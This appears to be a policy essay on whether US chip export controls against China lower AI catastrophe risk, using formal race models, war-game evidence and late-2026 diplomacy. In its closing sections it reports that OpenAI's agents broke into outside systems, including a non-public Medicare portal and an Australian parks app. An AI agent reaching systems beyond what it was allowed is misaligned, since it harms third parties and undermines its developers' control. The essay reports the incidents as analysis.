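In the formula, both countries improve at the same rate, so a fixed gap in computing power gives a fixed lag. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do most of the work of designing their successors, could change this. A developer with more chips could run more of these models and more of their experiments, and so improve its methods faster than its rival. Anthropic argues that a chip advantage would then compound into a lasting lead. Epoch AI also expects the lag in models to grow in this case, even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

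How much the lead would grow depends on how much extra chips speed up research. Suppose that each doubling of computing power makes AI research 20% faster. A country with 12 times as much computing power as its rival would then progress 1.9 times as fast, so the rival would make only about 6 months of progress while the country made 12. If each doubling adds just 2%, the rival would make about 11 months of progress. Strict enforcement is far more valuable in the first case than in the second. Nobody has measured the figure for research carried out mainly by AI.

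Skeptics give several reasons to doubt that a compute lead would become decisive. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum along which AI companies have been moving for years, and says its effects may be gradual. The lagging country could distil the leader's new models or steal its methods, as it can now, so discoveries would not stay in one country for long. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score in November that was above the previous trend. This might be a sign of acceleration, but Bogaart and her colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

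Faster progress could also shorten a lead. If AI research sped up equally in both countries, so that each made two years of ordinary progress in one year, a 12-fold gap in computing power would give the leader about 7 months instead of 15. The rival would be as far behind in capability as before, but the leader would have about half as much time for safety.

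## Whether a longer lead lowers the risk of catastrophe

A country with a lead over its rival could use the extra time to make its AI safer. But it may instead use that time to get further ahead, and the rival may turn to sabotage or war as it falls behind. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

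### A race between two teams

In the model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

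Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader can take that much care, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

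| Lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this model, a larger lead lowers the risk at every level of enmity until the risk reaches zero, which supports the basic case for denial. But denial lowers the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. If a cut-off raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, the risk would rise from 20% to about 38%. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed during the race, but they suggest reducing it beforehand by sharing technology, merging projects and building trust, all of which a cut-off makes harder.

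### What rivals know about each other

The model also has a surprising result, which is that teams may take less care when they know more. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
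|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it takes more care. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, even a strong team cuts corners when its rival is close behind. Openness can still help when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, as in the bottom row.

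In that model, once both teams have chosen their precautions, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20.

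They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to win the race. Publishing both sides' capabilities lowers the risk, compared with each side knowing only its own, unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, publishing capabilities raises the risk once decisiveness (*m*) passes 6. At that point, an advantage of 0.2 gives about a 77% chance of winning.

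Expecting recursive self-improvement complicates the case for seeking a lead. If an advantage of a few months will soon grow into an overwhelming one, a lead is worth a great deal, but the race is also more dangerous because so much depends on who wins. If small leads matter little, there is less reason to race or to cut off the rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War history to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. In the case of Sputnik, information intensified the race, because the Americans learned from the launch that their rival was closer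 than they had thought. They launched their own satellite four months later.

AI falls somewhere between these cases. Anyone can test a released Chinese model, and the measured gap of 4 to 8 months is small enough to encourage racing. The models that companies keep private are harder to judge, so American officials could also come to fear a Chinese breakthrough that hasn't happened. A cut-off would reduce both dangers if it opened a wide gap that both sides could see, but it would probably reduce neither if it added only a few months and left each side guessing how large the gap was.

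### When the follower can also cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, but the loser's AI can do harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well. Each side then takes less care, because it alone bears the burden of its precautions while both sides share the benefit. When neither side knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, each side chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it was already at the maximum.

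Their model also suggests why a follower might be careless. When small advantages decide the race and both capabilities are public, the follower's safety level equals the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the follower takes a tenth as much care as the leader. Amodei expects a Chinese developer to be less careful than an American one. The model gives the same result while China is behind, but it would also predict that an American company behind China would be less careful than its Chinese rival.

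*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when states use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing this work, report that a larger gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A very hostile state that has fallen behind presumably has less to lose by taking the risk.

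On this account, the worst cut-off is one that makes the rival much more hostile without making it much less capable. The present controls could produce something close to this. China still has skilled researchers, a growing chip industry and models only months behind, while its government complains of containment. A far stricter cut-off might keep China from building a dangerous model for several years, but the evidence on smuggling and domestic production makes this hard to count on.

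### Whether the leader uses its time for safety

These models make several assumptions that favour denial. They assume that anyone who goes slowly enough can be completely safe, and that each side judges the danger correctly. Most importantly, they assume that the leader gains nothing from finishing earlier than it needs to, so it uses its lead to take precautions. In reality, a company earns money from each new AI model, and a government may want military superiority.

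A cut-off that adds 4 months to the lead adds only one month of safety work if the leader spends a quarter of the extra time on safety. It adds none if the leader keeps developing at full speed, and it might reduce the time available for safety work if the extra chips and money go into faster research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more generally in *Against racing to AGI* that an actor is safe as long as it knows how to handle AI more capable than the AI it has built. When actors hurry, researchers spend less time with the systems at each level of capability, so they know less when the next level arrives.

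The autumn of 2026 was a first test of what leaders do. After Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, the step it had promised to take alone. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, which doesn't require anyone to stop training them. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with its above-trend score. The release shows little sign of a slowdown, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its word.

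OpenAI was forced to slow down after its agents attacked outside systems. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists pauses and a cancelled release that delayed the company by weeks to months. This shows that an American company will give up time after an alarming failure, even with Chinese developers only months behind, but not that a longer lead would have made it act before the failure. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

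The government's response was mild. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of checks by the companies, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board, but mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu notes that OpenAI unveiled a range of more independent AI products the same day. The company was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors, although Altman had delayed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

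In November Amodei was still outlining the law that would make American companies slow down together. A few months is a short time to judge a government, and legislation usually takes longer, but the record so far gives little reason to assume that the United States would use most of a longer lead for safety work. Companies have accepted outside scrutiny and stopped after accidents, but neither amounts to an agreed limit on how fast capability may grow.

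### Whether a slowdown is a gift to China

People who oppose pacing often argue that every month of American caution helps China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has described beating China as what matters most in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). If officials value the lead itself, a bigger lead doesn't make them more willing to give some of it up by slowing development.

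Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, answers this objection from the standpoint of American national security. He thinks the American advantage lies in having nine times as much computing power as China, rather than in a research lead of a few months. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each put half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China would have 0.5, a 17-fold difference. The United States could therefore limit the computing power it uses for research and still field far more AI workers, assistants for soldiers and cyber defenders.

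He also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could match the Chinese developer's computing power with 29% of its own and use the rest for safety, security and customers. By his numbers, each doubling of computing power speeds up research by about 43%. If the true figure were 2%, more chips would add little speed for the Americans to give up.

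Parrack's best point may be that theft and distillation could wipe out most of an American lead very quickly. American companies are not on track to keep out a determined government, so they need time to improve their security. Pausing to do that could protect the lead better than another few months of fast research. But his case for pacing also relies on the chip advantage lasting, so it supports export controls while rejecting the usual reason for them.

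Amodei expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead. It can't do so if only American companies slow down and Chinese progress is independent of theirs. It could if Chinese developers mostly follow American methods, if denying them technology slows them at the same time, or if a treaty limits both countries. These scenarios are easy to confuse, but only the last two restrict Chinese development.

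### Rivals inside the United States

American companies would keep racing one another even if China fell behind. Karpf describes them as racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". Removing the only rival ends the race in the two-team model, but removing one of several rivals helps much less. If enmity is 1, µ is 2 and all capabilities are public, going from five teams to four lowers the modelled chance of disaster from 67% to 61%.

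American companies are probably less hostile to one another than the two governments are, so the example overstates the danger among them. A small extension of the model allows for this. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.5 ahead of China, with an enmity of 0.9. It can raise its safety level to 0.5 before the American rival has reason to overtake it, and to 0.56 before China does. If denial widens the lead over China to 0.9, the limit set by China rises to 1, but the American rival still limits the leader to 0.5.

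Denial lowers the risk considerably only if China is the rival that keeps American companies from slowing down. Even when China isn't the main commercial rival, it may be a political obstacle to slowing down, since companies and officials cite it when they resist regulation. If China fell three years behind, that excuse would be weaker. Politicians might then regulate, or they might find another reason not to. A model of a race can't settle which, because the answer depends on American politics.

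Companies could agree to slow down together, but each would be tempted to cheat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this temptation when companies keep their best models private for some time before release. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its rivals notice and respond. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting secret progress. But Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that hostile rivals may take more risks if they learn they are nearly level, so an evaluator might do better to confirm that each company is below an agreed limit without publishing a ranking.

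Other countries matter too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the projects could never have afforded to train a frontier model. But the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, so the longer a pause lasted, the more projects it would have to cover.

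### A rival that sees its chance disappearing

Denial could also provoke the rival, since a government that expects to become permanently weaker may prefer to fight now. International relations scholars call this preventive war and often cite fast technological change as a cause. Amodei wants an overwhelming American advantage, and Bauschard asks him how China would react to it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one side may see its own preparations as reasonable hedging while the other sees them as aggression.

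A rough calculation helps to separate the possible reactions. Let *L* be what China would lose if the United States gained a decisive advantage, and *p* the chance, as Beijing sees it, that this happens if China does nothing. Let *a* be the chance that an attack prevents it, and *W* the cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile to Beijing if *apL* > *W*, or

*p* > *W*/(*aL*).

Suppose a war would do China harm equal to 40% of *L* and have an even chance of success. Beijing would need to be at least 80% sure of an American breakthrough before it attacked. If sabotage by cyberattack did harm equal to only 5% of *L* and had a 30% chance of success, Beijing would need to be only 17% sure. A cut-off that raised *p* from 10% to 30% would therefore make sabotage attractive but not war. These numbers are invented, but sabotage and theft would harm China so much less than an invasion that they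 are the likelier responses under almost any assumptions. The danger is that sabotage leads to retaliation and then to a war that neither government chose.

Historical evidence partly supports each side. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off most of its oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months later. A chip embargo is less urgent for China than the oil embargo was for Japan, because China's ships and aircraft can operate without Nvidia's latest chips, whereas Japan's navy would have run out of fuel. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, which no country had in 1941.

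The research on arms races and war that Emery-Xu and colleagues review has mixed results. One study found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that those involving nuclear build-ups were not. The nuclear finding fits the view that deterrence would hold. In one model, however, a strong state is more likely to attack when a rival's weapon seems close to completion than when the rival only has a programme. If the same is true of AI, the most dangerous period would come just before an American breakthrough, when Chinese leaders believed it was only months away.

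### Taiwan

A cut-off already keeps China from buying the best chips made at TSMC's foundries in Taiwan, so China would lose less than America if a war or blockade stopped production. A stricter cut-off would reduce China's loss further, which weakens one reason for a Chinese leader to show restraint. That reason is probably minor compared with the deaths and economic damage a war would cause.

Attacking Taiwan would also be a slow way to stop an American AI project. American companies would keep the chips they already own, about nine times China's total by Parrack's estimate, and could continue training with them for years. If Chinese leaders feared a breakthrough within months, destroying the factories would do little to prevent it, because the lost chips would not have reached data centres in time. An attack would make more sense if Beijing expected a long contest decided by the number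 of new chips.

War games can show how much each side might lose in such an attack. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, varying the assumptions about weapons and allies. Taiwan remained autonomous in most runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members, and China's navy suffered enormous losses. These results support the reply that Beijing has good reason not to invade. However, every run began with the invasion under way, so the results aren't evidence about whether an AI cut-off would make an invasion more likely.

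Games about AI races come closer to that question but provide weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The organisers reported that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity was critical, and that players often made international agreements that then came under strain. These are their impressions of games in which players faced no real consequences, and the organisers did not compare sessions with and without a chip cut-off.

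Deterrence would probably prevent a deliberate invasion over chips, at least while Chinese leaders doubt that language models will soon lead to superintelligence. When American officials announce that superintelligence is near, that it will decide which country dominates, and that China must not have it, they give Beijing the beliefs that would make a preventive attack seem reasonable. Letting China catch up would also be dangerous, because some Americans would begin to argue for sabotaging Chinese projects before it was too late.

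### Controls and talks in the same week

Events in late 2026 suggest that a country can deny a rival AI technology and still cooperate with it to a limited extent. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

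On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), American officials expected Beijing to wait until after the visit to respond. The meeting went ahead and was friendly. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding, a brief hug and an hour of talks.

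Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a government can't easily show that a person made a decision rather than just approved a machine's choice.

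The Shenzhen meeting left the dispute over chips unsettled and produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The presidents also didn't agree to slow AI development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Xi's language is closer to that of AI safety, but it doesn't commit him to any particular limit.

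So far, the conflict between denying China technology and negotiating with it has weakened denial more than diplomacy. Trump defended the Commerce Department's delay in acting against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, by saying that acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China". He described the cabinet's dispute as one between a secretary who wanted to be friendly with China and another who wanted a blow-up. An administration that values good relations may keep talking to Beijing while enforcing its rules less strictly, and it would then have no treaty and little lead.

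The two policies may also coexist comfortably only while both are modest. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December. China could still answer the November rule with new restrictions on minerals. Talks about emergencies can survive such quarrels because both sides benefit from avoiding an accidental war. An agreement to stop training more powerful models would require much more from a government that was also losing its supply of chips.

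*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that combines the two policies. The follower gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as countries without nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology. Both sides keep to the bargain because each does better than it would by racing. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow. A moderate American lead might therefore make a deal easier, while trying to maximize the lead could remove the reason to make one.

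The United States might share AI safety methods, medical tools or supervised computing power with China while refusing to sell it the means to train a frontier model. The two governments could discuss such an exchange in the dialogue they agreed to in September, but neither has publicly offered one. Bessent says Washington wants to "de-risk" rather than decouple from China, which at least does not rule one out.

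The incident channel has a more immediate use. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia, a friendly country. If similar agents broke into a Chinese government network during a dispute over chips, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. A prompt call from Washington over the channel might prevent retaliation, but Berkowitz points out it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.
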